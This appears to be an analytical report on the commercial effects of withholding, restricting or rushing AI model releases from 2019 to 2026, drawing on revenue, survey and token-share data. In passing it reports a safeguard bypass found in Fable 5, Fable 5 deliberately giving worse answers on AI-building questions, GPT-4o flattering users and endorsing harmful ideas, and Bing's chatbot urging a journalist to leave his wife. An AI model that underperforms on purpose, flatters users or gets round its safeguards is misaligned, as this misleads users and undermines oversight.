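Menlo's 2024 survey offers some evidence that caution helped developers win customers. Companies moving to a new model cited "security and safety considerations" slightly more often than price or performance. But that answer combines security with safety, so a company worried about leaks of its own data would choose it as readily as one worried about misuse of AI. This result is too weak to show whether buyers pay for caution.

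Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, reported that Anthropic's revenue run rate grew from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026. For part of that time, the company kept Mythos, its most capable model, off the general market. Revenue might have grown faster with Mythos on sale, though nobody can observe how much faster. But a company that grew fivefold in five months was not ceding the market by holding a model back.

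Anthropic released most of its models at least as fast as its rivals did, so it is not an example of a company that released late and won anyway. It released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 by early February. Menlo credits Opus 4.5 with making agents practical, and agent traffic on OpenRouter tripled within a week. Anthropic restricted only a few models and uses in this period, and the products that earned the money were on sale throughout. It seems likely that caution had a modest commercial effect, positive or negative, and that a very good coding product far outweighed it.

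### How long a withheld capability stays exclusive

Developers have little time to sell a new capability before free alternatives catch up. Sebastian Raschka (2026), an AI researcher and writer, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that at the start of December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October the research group Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in cybersecurity, the skill that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos.

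How much a release delay shortens a closed developer's exclusive sales period depends on how open-weight developers catch up. They may advance at their own pace, regardless of what others release. In that case, a closed developer that finishes a model three months ahead of them and holds it back for two has one month left to sell something they can't match. If it holds the model for four months, a free equivalent arrives first, so the developer loses its exclusive sales period and the delay no longer keeps the capability from anyone. With a six-month lead in cybersecurity, the same four-month delay would leave two months of exclusive sales.

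But if rivals catch up by learning from the closed models, they can't start until those models are available. A delay then postpones their progress too, and the careful developer loses much less of its exclusive period. There is some evidence that rivals learn this way. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract some 16 million exchanges from Claude for distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data for Kimi K3.

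Taboga gives two reasons to think distillation is less powerful than it sounds. Developers increasingly hide the intermediate reasoning that would be most useful to copy. An imitator also learns to follow the path the original takes, but not how to recover from a mistake. If the imitator has a 1% chance of leaving that path at each step, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a 100-step task. A copy might therefore match the original on a short benchmark but do much worse on a long job, so a three-month lag on benchmarks may understate the lag in real work.

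Closed rivals are usually a more immediate threat than open ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) calls the leading models "nearly indistinguishable". A few days after Kimi K3 came out, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it. Some commentators suspect that American developers keep finished models in reserve to answer releases like Kimi K3, although there is no public evidence of this. If they did, they would lose little by holding a model back until a rival released a competing one.

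### Where lock-in may be growing

Even if customers can switch suppliers easily today, they may not be able to in two years. According to Taboga, a customer who switched would have to rebuild an assistant's memory of past conversations, the permissions and settings of coding agents, links to other software, and tests written around one model's behavior. Banks and hospitals also have contracts about data handling and liability, which a new supplier must match before they can switch.

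Users have paid more to avoid the trouble of switching models. Taboga cites research on OpenRouter's traffic from May to September 2025, when closed models handled about 80% of tokens at an average price of $1.86 per million, compared with $0.23 for open models with about 90% of their performance. By July 2026 much of this loyalty to closed models had gone, at least on OpenRouter. One startup, Lindy, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. The trouble of switching delays a move until the savings are large enough to justify it.

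Customers may find it harder to switch agent-building tools than to switch models. In *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, Marshall (2026) reports an August survey in which 52 of 75 companies using OpenAI's agent tools made them their main platform, compared with 17 of 45 using Anthropic's. The samples are small, but they suggest that Anthropic could lose customers more easily than its revenue implies, since a company that uses Claude inside OpenAI's framework or a framework of its own can replace Claude without rebuilding everything else. The a16z survey also found that switching costs were rising and that many OpenAI customers still ran older models because they worked well enough.

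Bundling AI with existing products hasn't been enough for Google to win customers' spending on models. In VentureBeat's September survey, 68% of companies used Google Cloud or Gemini for AI in live operations, compared with 41% for OpenAI, yet Google's share of API spending fell by more than half in the year to September. Bundling seems to work better for finished applications. Established software companies have 91% of AI spending in IT departments and 68% in human resources, where SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) identifies ServiceNow and Workday as the winners. Newer AI companies have 96% of AI spending in coding, where no established company dominated the work.

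Shared standards make it easier to switch models. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024, is a common method for connecting models to outside tools and data, so a company can reuse a connection it built for one model with another. Anthropic was the smaller firm at the time, which fits Katz and Shapiro's prediction that smaller firms will favor compatibility. A company still has to set up credentials and access rules for each supplier. OpenRouter's single interface makes switching even easier, but it doesn't carry over a user's stored memory or an agent's settings.

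Companies can also avoid lock-in by adapting an open-weight model themselves. The programming company Cursor did this with a Chinese model, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). Only 10% of AI developers train models further like this, up from 6% a year earlier, and 91% of those rely on outside partners. For most companies, then, this is not yet a realistic alternative.

The least settled question is whether user data will give one developer a lasting lead. OpenAI's huge consumer base gives it a record of which answers people prefer, Anthropic has data from business use, and Google has its web index and YouTube. None of these has clearly done so yet. OpenAI had by far the most users in 2023 but lost its lead among businesses, and Google's data didn't keep its share of API spending from falling. Anthropic's coding data may now matter more, because a coding agent's work produces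 a clear signal of success or failure. If so, Anthropic should hold a lead in coding through several rounds of rivals' releases. Market shares alone can't show a data advantage, because a better product without one would also win customers.

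## AI releases held back or rushed, 2019 to 2025

Market data can't show what would have happened if a developer had released a model sooner. The delays of 2019 to 2025 give slightly better evidence, because in most of them a rival released something similar while the careful developer waited. A developer can delay a model for a long time and lose nothing if nobody else has one, so the table gives both the length of each delay and the head start it gave a rival.

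| Model held back | Length of delay | Who reached the public first | Their head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size (OpenAI) | 9 months | Two students, with a copy | 2 to 3 months |
| LaMDA (Google) | 22 months from first showing | OpenAI, with ChatGPT | 16 weeks |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 7 to 11 months | OpenAI, with ChatGPT | 15 weeks |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 7 months | Nobody | None |
| DALL-E 2 (OpenAI) | 6 months | Midjourney, then Stability AI | 11 weeks and 5 weeks |
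| Imagen (Google) | 20 months | Midjourney, then Stability AI | About a year and a half |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI) | Over 2 years | ElevenLabs | Over 2 years |

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 and published only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, in November. OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019).

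Four outside groups studied GPT-2 in the meantime. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the next largest 6.72, and this small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also watched online forums and found people discussing misuse, but no strong evidence that anyone had misused the model.

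The delay stopped working as a safeguard before the nine months were up. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had yet published a full-size copy. Then two master's students with no experience of language modeling built one with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and published the weights. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues pointed out in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to copy. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also planned to publish a copy and decided against it after talking to other researchers, but the delay could work only if every group held back.

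OpenAI lost no customers by delaying GPT-2, because it was not yet selling a product. A year after the final GPT-2 release, it was charging for access to GPT-3, a much larger successor, and again restricting access by admitting customers from a waiting list. The students' copy of GPT-2 never became a business. The delay may have helped OpenAI by drawing attention to the company. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the delay with Anthropic's limited release of Mythos in 2026 and finds "elements of a publicity stunt" in both.

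### LaMDA, Claude and the launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI expected little from ChatGPT when it launched on 30 November 2022. Staff bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2023). ChatGPT reached a million users in five days. Some safety employees hadn't noticed the launch. OpenAI had nearly decided not to release ChatGPT, according to a Forbes report quoted by Willison (2025).

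Google had been working for years on a similar chatbot, first called Meena and then LaMDA, developed by its researchers Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer. They asked Google to let outside researchers use it and to build it into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users. Later they asked for a public demonstration. Executives turned them down, at least once because the program fell short of company standards for safety and fairness, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*.

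In 2022 Google let people try a tightly limited version. But its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on the podcast Cheeky Pint in 2026 that the version he had seen was "a lot more toxic" and that Google couldn't have released it then.

Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public 16 weeks after ChatGPT's release. A year after that release, Google still had nothing on sale to match GPT-4. Pichai concedes that Google was behind on the most advanced models, and thinks outsiders noticed its recovery with Gemini 2.5, which came out 28 months after ChatGPT. Google could survive being behind for so long because its revenue was nearly $283 billion in 2022, most of it from search advertising. Its models are now among the best, but businesses spend much less on them than on Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

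The delay also led De Freitas and Shazeer to leave Google in late 2021 and found Character, a startup whose software let users talk to invented characters. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license Character's technology and hire the two men back. Character announced its bankruptcy in October 2026.

Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it trained its first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research. In *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo writes that the company decided that summer not to release it, about three months before ChatGPT came out, and estimates that the decision probably cost it billions of dollars. Amodei said the company held the model back because a release might start a race. According to NDTV, he said on a podcast in 2026 that waiting was "very commercially expensive" and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead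 in consumer AI because of it.

Amodei estimated that Anthropic's restraint gained the world "a few months." The race began anyway, and the restraint may not have removed the pressure on OpenAI. The New York Times reported in 2023 that some OpenAI executives wanted to launch a chatbot quickly because they feared a rival would do so first.

Fear of starting a race explains only part of the delay. Anthropic launched Claude 15 weeks after ChatGPT came out, and didn't open a website for consumer sign-ups until July 2023. The company had about 50 employees in the summer of 2022 and might have struggled to serve millions of users. So Claude might not have had ChatGPT's success even if Anthropic had released it first.

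Anthropic recovered by selling to businesses. A year after Claude launched, its third generation was by some measures the most capable model on sale. Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI in revenue, though OpenAI still leads among consumers.

OpenAI was itself holding back its best model when it launched ChatGPT. It had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months testing it and making it safer. When it released the model in March 2023, on the same day Anthropic launched Claude, no rival had released anything as good. GPT-4's delay was roughly as long as Claude's but did not visibly hurt OpenAI, because the company was far enough ahead and already had a popular product on sale.

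### DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion

No publicly available image generator matched OpenAI's DALL-E 2 when it appeared in spring 2022. OpenAI first gave access to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, then added 1,000 people a week. At that rate, admitting a million people would have taken 19 years. In July, OpenAI began inviting a million people from the waiting list and charging $15 for 115 extra requests (*DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022).

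OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL·E on 28 September 2022. In *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), the company said that watching real users had helped it improve its filters against sexual and violent images. By then 1.5 million people were making more than 2 million images a day.

Midjourney, a small company with a closed model, opened its service to everyone in July 2022. Stability AI first gave the weights of Stable Diffusion to just over a thousand researchers, then published them in August. Stable Diffusion lacked the filters that stopped DALL-E 2 from depicting public figures, as ETCentric reported in *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). A user quoted in the blog post *DALL-E Now Available Without Waitlist* (2022) thought DALL-E had "missed the boat".

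That judgment was premature, because a year later OpenAI was building DALL-E 3 into ChatGPT, which already had a huge audience. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT a better image generator in March 2025, users made more than 700 million images in the first week, or about 100 million a day. That was 50 times DALL-E's rate in September 2022. OpenAI had lost an early lead with hobbyists and programmers because of its waiting list, but ChatGPT later gave it a much better way to reach ordinary users.

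Google waited longer to release its image model, Imagen. Its researchers described the model in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022) but decided against releasing code or a public demonstration, citing possible misuse and the mostly unfiltered web data behind the model. Google didn't add Imagen to Bard until February 2024, so a year after the paper it had almost no place in a market its researchers had helped create. But in September 2025 a new image model, nicknamed Nano Banana, took the Gemini app to the top of Apple's download chart. Pichai cites the model as a sign of Google's recovery.

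Stability AI did the most to fill the gap but kept little of the value. In 2022 it raised $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion, according to Futurism. By November 2023 it was looking for buyers while investors pressed its founder, Emad Mostaque, to resign, as Bergen and Metz reported in *Fresh off an Intel investment, Stability AI looks for buyers* (2023). It had projected 2023 revenue of $11 million against costs of $153 million, according to *Instability at Stability AI*. Mostaque and the core team behind Stable Diffusion left in March 2024. Some of that team founded Black Forest Labs, which investors valued at more than $3 billion in late 2025.

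Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that Stability AI's models produced about 80% of AI-generated images online in 2024, when the company earned about $50 million. Anyone could run the models without paying Stability AI, so their wide use brought in very little revenue. Sacra credits the company's wider adoption by media, gaming and advertising businesses to its move from open releases to paid services with safety filters.

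Stability AI, which now makes tools for creative professionals, announced $76 million in new funding in August 2026 from investors including Sony Music and Universal Music (Stability AI, 2026). Midjourney never published its model weights. It charged for subscriptions and reportedly had sales of about $200 million in 2023.

Stability AI was badly managed, so it is a poor test of open weights in general. According to The Decoder, Mostaque made unrealistic promises, and talks with possible customers such as Samsung and Canva failed. A better-run company might have earned more from the same model. But careful rivals lost less business to Stability AI than its popularity suggested, because most of its users weren't paying anyone.

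### Voice Engine and ElevenLabs

In late 2022, OpenAI developed Voice Engine, which can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. It announced the tool in March 2024 but gave access only to a small group of partners, citing the risk of impersonation in an election year. A year later it still hadn't opened the tool to the public, but it used the technology for the ready-made voices in ChatGPT and in its speech service, so it gave up only part of the commercial value.

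ElevenLabs, a speech-synthesis startup, released its voice-cloning tool in January 2023. Within days, anonymous users were making celebrities appear to say hateful things, and the company restricted cloning to paying customers. A year later, a fake recording of President Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters not to vote in a primary election. Investigators linked the recording to ElevenLabs' software.

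In the same month, investors valued ElevenLabs at $1.1 billion, a figure that rose to $3.3 billion a year later and $11 billion in early 2026. This is the clearest case of a less cautious company entering a market that a careful one had left open and keeping it. ElevenLabs became more careful by adding checks on who could clone a voice and tools to trace recordings, but it added many of them after it had customers.

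Voice cloning was a minor concern for OpenAI, however, and ElevenLabs had been selling its product for 14 months when OpenAI announced Voice Engine. OpenAI might have lost the market to ElevenLabs even if it had released Voice Engine immediately.

### Launches that went wrong

Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model for scientists, in November 2022 and withdrew it three days later, after scientists showed that it produced fluent articles full of false claims and invented references. ChatGPT had the same fault but became hugely popular two weeks later. Meta had presented Galactica as a tool for writing scientific papers, while OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview and warned that it made mistakes. Meta recovered in 2023, when its Llama models made it the leading American publisher of open weights.

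Microsoft added a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Users soon reported wrong answers and disturbing conversations, including one in which the chatbot told a New York Times journalist that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft limited the length of chats within days and loosened the limits over the following weeks. The incidents don't seem to have driven users away from Bing, but the early launch didn't attract many either. Bing handled 3.4% of the world's searches at the end of 2023, less than a percentage point more than before the launch, according to estimates by the traffic analytics firm Statcounter.

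The most expensive mistake was in an advertisement for Google's Bard, which wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. On 8 February 2023, the day the mistake became widely known, shares in Google's parent company fell by almost 8%, cutting its market value by about $100 billion. The shares recovered within about two months. Google's staff criticised the launch as rushed, and in March the head of Bard assured them that Bard was "not search", as Mollman reported in *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (2023). Google replaced the underlying model several times and renamed the product Gemini a year after announcing it.

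In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to look for dangers in new models, down from months in the past. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient.

Two weeks later OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and ChatGPT began to flatter users and endorse harmful ideas. The company withdrew the update within days and admitted that some testers had felt something was off. ChatGPT still grew from about 500 million weekly users that spring to 800 million by October.

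Developers that rush a release may face the consequences long after launch, and in court rather than in the market. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that it had compressed GPT-4o's safety testing into one week in 2024 to get ahead of Google. OpenAI denied responsibility for the death.

### Why ChatGPT's head start lasted

Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to Americans in August 2022, and Character opened its service in September, both before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Neither caught on as ChatGPT did, so going first wasn't enough. But by one estimate ChatGPT had 100 million users in January 2023, before the public could use Bard or Claude. Many of those users were choosing a chatbot for the first time, and OpenAI then gave them GPT-4 before rivals could offer something clearly better.

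Businesses mostly chose an AI model later than consumers did. They spent little on models in 2023, and much of the growth in their spending came after Claude had caught up, so Anthropic's 15-week delay lost it few of the customers it now depends on. The delay hurt Anthropic much more in the consumer market, because many consumers made their choice during those weeks.

The seven delays include one strong case of caution ceding a market, to ChatGPT, and one plausible case, to ElevenLabs. Neither winner was simply careless. OpenAI had used human feedback to train ChatGPT to refuse many harmful requests, which Pichai says Google hadn't finished doing with LaMDA. This training also made the chatbot more pleasant to use.

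### Safety and the other reasons for waiting

Developers rarely wait for safety reasons alone. Google's executives feared for its reputation and advertising revenue as well as for users. A chatbot that answers questions directly gives people less reason to click on advertisements, as Aaron Levie of Box argued soon after ChatGPT came out, according to TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*. Tools built on Google's LaMDA also invented restaurants when people asked for recommendations. If Google would have waited anyway because its chatbot was unreliable or threatened its main business, concern for safety didn't cause its loss to OpenAI.

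OpenAI's waiting list for DALL-E 2 gave the company time to improve its filters, but it also limited computing costs while OpenAI worked out what to charge. Google's stated reasons for holding back Imagen included the contents of its training data, which could have harmed others but also embarrassed Google or exposed it to lawsuits.

Companies also have reasons to describe a delay as caution later. Pichai and Amodei were both looking back from 2026, when it was more flattering to have chosen to wait than to have been slow. Amodei's account has better support, because Anthropic wrote in March 2023, before anyone knew how large the consumer market would become, that it had chosen not to deploy Claude the year before. But it gave a slightly different reason then, saying that it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and that it had begun to release Claude once the gap between Claude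 and the best public models had narrowed. On that reasoning, a careful developer gives up its lead on purpose, and losing market share is a foreseeable result.

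## The restricted and suspended releases of 2026

American developers restricted, delayed or withdrew a leading model four times between April and September 2026. By then payment companies and routing services were publishing monthly figures on what businesses bought, so anyone can compare sales before and after each episode. No such figures exist for GPT-2 or LaMDA. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, came out while Fable 5 was off the market.

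| Date | Developer | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic | Gave Mythos Preview to selected partners only | Anthropic |
| 9 June | Anthropic | Released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to vetted partners | Anthropic |
| 12 June | Anthropic | Suspended both models for all users | US government, by export-control order |
| 16 June | Z.ai | Announced GLM-5.2, an open-weight coding model | Z.ai |
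| 26 June | OpenAI | Previewed GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners | OpenAI, at the White House's request |
| 1 July | Anthropic | Restored Fable 5 | US government, which lifted the order on 30 June |
| 9 July | OpenAI | Released GPT-5.6 to everyone | OpenAI |
| 7 August | OpenAI | Slowed work on Astra and its release | OpenAI, under its own safety policy |
| 1 September | OpenAI | Said it would release Astra soon, with limits on its hacking skills | OpenAI |

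### Nine weeks of Mythos Preview

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own code and in open-source software. The model had found bugs in every major operating system and web browser and could write exploits for them, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. Anthropic later extended the programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

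Everyone else waited until 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, for Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and some biological requests. Amodei presumably got his figure of four months by counting from when Anthropic had a working model.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have lost customers in those nine weeks. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that in April Anthropic passed OpenAI for the first time in Ramp's count of businesses paying for AI, by 34.4% to 32.3%. Anthropic's revenue also kept growing fast.

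No rival was selling a comparable model at the time, though, so customers could not switch to one. OpenAI was finishing a similar model and also planned to limit it to a small set of companies. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that looks for dangers in its models, expected other developers to catch up in six to 18 months. Like GPT-4's six months of testing, the Mythos case is therefore poor evidence about a developer that waits while an equally good rival is on sale. Graham also told Axios that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available, so the restriction may not have denied customers a product they would otherwise have had in April.

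Holding the model back brought Anthropic a great deal of attention, some of which probably helped it sell its other models, although its share of businesses had already been climbing for a year. The attention also had a downside. When the government shut off Fable 5 in June, the AI researcher Yann LeCun said that fearmongering about AI had been "hoisted by its own petard", according to *Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days*. Anthropic had spent two months telling officials how dangerous its model was, so it had little reason to be surprised when they acted on it.

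### Whether cost or safety limited Mythos

Sceptics doubt that danger was the main reason for the limits. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* describes their alternative explanation, that Mythos is huge and expensive to run. Anthropic may not have had the computing power to sell it widely in April, and the large computing deals it signed later may have made the June release possible.

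Parts of this fit the record. In May VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* listed a shortage of computing power among the threats to Anthropic's lead. Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* reported that demand had strained the company's supply, and that it had secured capacity from Amazon, Google and Broadcom and rented a large data center tied to Elon Musk. Prices also fit. Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a third-party guide, puts the partners' price at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, while Fable 5 launched at $50 per million output tokens. If prices follow running costs, Fable 5, which Anthropic sold in June, was much cheaper to run than Mythos Preview, which it held back in April.

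If the sceptics are right, the restriction cost Anthropic very little. Its Opus models sold for $25 per million output tokens, a fifth of the Mythos Preview price. If Mythos also needed five times the computing power per token, Anthropic would have earned the same from a given set of chips with either model. As long as Opus customers were using all its computing capacity, selling Mythos would have added no revenue.

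But a shortage doesn't explain why Anthropic denied nearly everyone access, when it could have charged a high price and capped usage. It did both with Fable 5 in July, and the price alone seems to have kept demand down. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, Fable made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic in its first month back. OpenAI also planned to restrict its comparable model, and it may not have had the same shortage.

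Some evidence also supports Anthropic's explanation. Dianne Na Penn of Anthropic told Fortune that the company released Fable 5 when it did because it had become more confident in its guardrails (Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026)). In the month before the launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards against hacking, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In April, before anyone could know how the computing deals would turn out, it had said it would first try new safeguards on a less powerful Opus model.

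Both motives were probably at work. The safeguards and the extra capacity arrived in the same few weeks, so the release date isn't enough to distinguish between them. The release also came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares, which a skeptic could see as another motive.

### Keeping a model away from imitators

Withholding a model also protects it from distillation. The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic complained of in February averaged about 670 exchanges each, few enough to hide easily among millions of customers. To get the same amount of material through 40 partners known to Anthropic, an imitator would need 400,000 exchanges from each.

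A developer can keep some of this protection after general release by limiting what the released model can do. Fable 5 gave deliberately worse answers to questions about building powerful AI models, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic could defend this on safety grounds, but it also handicaps competitors, and developers complained about it.

There is little sign that the restriction on Mythos slowed Chinese developers. Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 a week after Fable 5 appeared, too soon to have made much use of Fable's answers in training. David Sacks still described GLM-5.2 as "just a tick below Opus 4.8". Z.ai may have reached that level by its own work or by learning from older American models, which stayed on sale while Mythos was restricted.

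Suspected distillation by Chinese labs also came up as a possible reason for the June order, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), which cites Semafor. If officials had that in mind, the order that stopped Anthropic's sales also protected the company's lead. Anthropic says something else triggered the order.

### Fable 5 off the market

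According to Anthropic, researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. On Friday 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), whose script tested the service once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time that day. In its error message, Anthropic suggested Opus 4.8 as a replacement.

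Anthropic tested the Amazon method on older and weaker models, including one of Moonshot's, and found that these models could identify the same flaws. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the method more than 99% of the time. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after 18 full days.

*Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days* counted the prompt tokens that each developer's models processed on OpenRouter in June and concluded that GLM had taken Anthropic's share.

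| Week in June | All prompt tokens | Anthropic | GLM | DeepSeek | MiniMax | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 8 | 24 trillion | 19.1% | 0% | 28.9% | 12.0% | 10.5% | 3.4% |
| 9 to 15 | 29 trillion | 20.7% | 0% | 24.5% | 15.6% | 8.7% | 2.9% |
| 16 to 22 | 32 trillion | 17.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% | 11.6% | 7.7% | 4.3% |
| 23 to 29 | 32 trillion | 17.6% | 6.7% | 22.1% | 11.3% | 7.3% | 4.5% |

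Anthropic's share fell 3.1 points from its peak, but only 1.5 points from its level before it released Fable 5. Its volume in the last week, 5.6 trillion tokens, was about a fifth higher than in the first. DeepSeek's share fell 6.8 points over the same month, although no government had acted against it.

The daily figures in the same analysis are the best evidence against its conclusion. GLM models normally processed about 63 billion tokens a day. On Monday 15 June, the first working day without Fable 5, they processed 50 billion. On Tuesday, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, they processed 262 billion. So Fable's users did not switch to GLM on that first working day, and GLM traffic rose only when Z.ai announced a new model.

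GLM-5.2 cost about a tenth as much as Fable 5 and would surely have attracted customers even without the suspension. The suspension may have made some of them more willing to try it, but nobody can tell how many. The price gap overstates the saving on a finished task, because GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens where GPT-5.5 used 16,000.

The count also appears incomplete. The GLM row seems to leave out the older GLM-5.1, which had about 1.8% of the traffic in the first week, according to the daily figures. With GLM-5.1 included, GLM's share rose from roughly 1.8% to 7.2%, a smaller rise than the table shows. The eight listed developers' shares add up to 99.8% in the first week and 95.2% in the last. The first total leaves almost no traffic for other developers in early June, though the service has 446 models, so the analyst may have counted smaller developers only in the later weeks. As a share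 of the eight developers' combined traffic, Anthropic fell from 19.1% to 18.5%.

American developers' share on OpenRouter also kept falling after Fable 5 came back. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together had 29.4% in the last week of June, compared with 23% in the week of 20 July by Taboga's slightly different count. Cheap Chinese models were gaining share whether or not Fable 5 was on sale.

### Other records of the same weeks

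Vercel and Slash also publish figures for the same period as Ramp. Vercel routes software developers' requests to AI models and values those requests at list prices. Slash adds up spending on its payment cards.

| Anthropic's position | May | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of spending on Vercel's gateway | 65% | 61% | 65% |
| Share of tokens on Vercel's gateway | not given | 32% | 30% |
| Share of Ramp's businesses that paid Anthropic | 41.0% | 42.4% | 43.5% |
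| Share of AI spending on Slash cards | not given | 48% | 68% |

The dip and recovery in spending on Vercel's gateway may reflect a good May rather than a temporary loss. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that June's figure was in line with April's, before anyone outside a partner programme could use a Mythos-class model.

In Ramp's data, Anthropic gained 1.4 points in the month of the suspension, while OpenAI stayed flat. Customers who tried cheap models mostly added them to what they already had. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that 93.2% of the businesses paying for platforms that host open models were also paying Anthropic.

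Slash's records are the only ones in which June looks bad for Anthropic. *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* reports that total AI spending on Slash's cards fell by 39% from May to June and then doubled, and that spending on Anthropic went from just below spending on OpenAI to more than twice as much. That swing is too large for Fable 5 to have caused, since Fable accounted for 11.4% of what businesses spent on Anthropic's models in Ramp's data after a full month on sale. Slash warns that occasional large charges from single customers move its totals, and one or two such charges would be enough to produce the swing.

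Vercel's July figures are the strongest evidence that the suspension did harm. When Fable 5 came back, its daily volume returned almost exactly to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it had not used it before (Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026)). This is partly because more teams can try a model in a month than in four days. But if every early team had returned and used it as much as before, total volume should have been well above the old level, so some of them must have left or cut back. They may only have gone back to Opus, which Anthropic also sells.

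Fable 5 also came back on worse terms. Subscribers could at first use only half of their weekly allowance on it, and after 12 July they had to pay by usage. The new filter redirected more harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8. Users complained, and *Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days* found that anger on the forums it tracked shifted from the government to Anthropic. The caps can't explain anything in the June table, which ends before Fable returned, but they make July's sales a poor measure of how many customers left because of the suspension.

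Anthropic's total revenue shows no visible effect from the order. Before the order, the company told investors to expect $10.9 billion in second-quarter revenue and a run rate above $50 billion by the end of July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Second-quarter revenue exceeded $11.5 billion and the run rate reached $65 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026).

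A rough estimate suggests the loss is invisible because it was small. At a run rate of about $52 billion, Anthropic took in about $2.6 billion in 18 days. If Fable 5 would have supplied 11.4% of that, and customers bought nothing in its place, the company lost about $300 million, less than 3% of the quarter's revenue. If they did the same work on Opus at half the price, it lost half as much.

### GPT-5.6 in stages

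For 13 days, only government-approved partners could use GPT-5.6, through OpenAI's API and its coding agent Codex. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* explained that ChatGPT users had to wait. OpenAI complied with the request but said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

The delay had little visible effect on sales. The share of Ramp's businesses paying OpenAI was 39.5% in June and 39.7% in July, although total AI adoption grew faster. The most powerful version, GPT-5.6 Sol, made up a quarter of the tokens those businesses bought from OpenAI in July, and they spent about a third more on it than on Fable 5. OpenAI's share of tokens on Vercel's gateway also rose, from 10.3% to 12.8%, but most of the added volume went to OpenAI's cheapest model and was unrelated to the new one.

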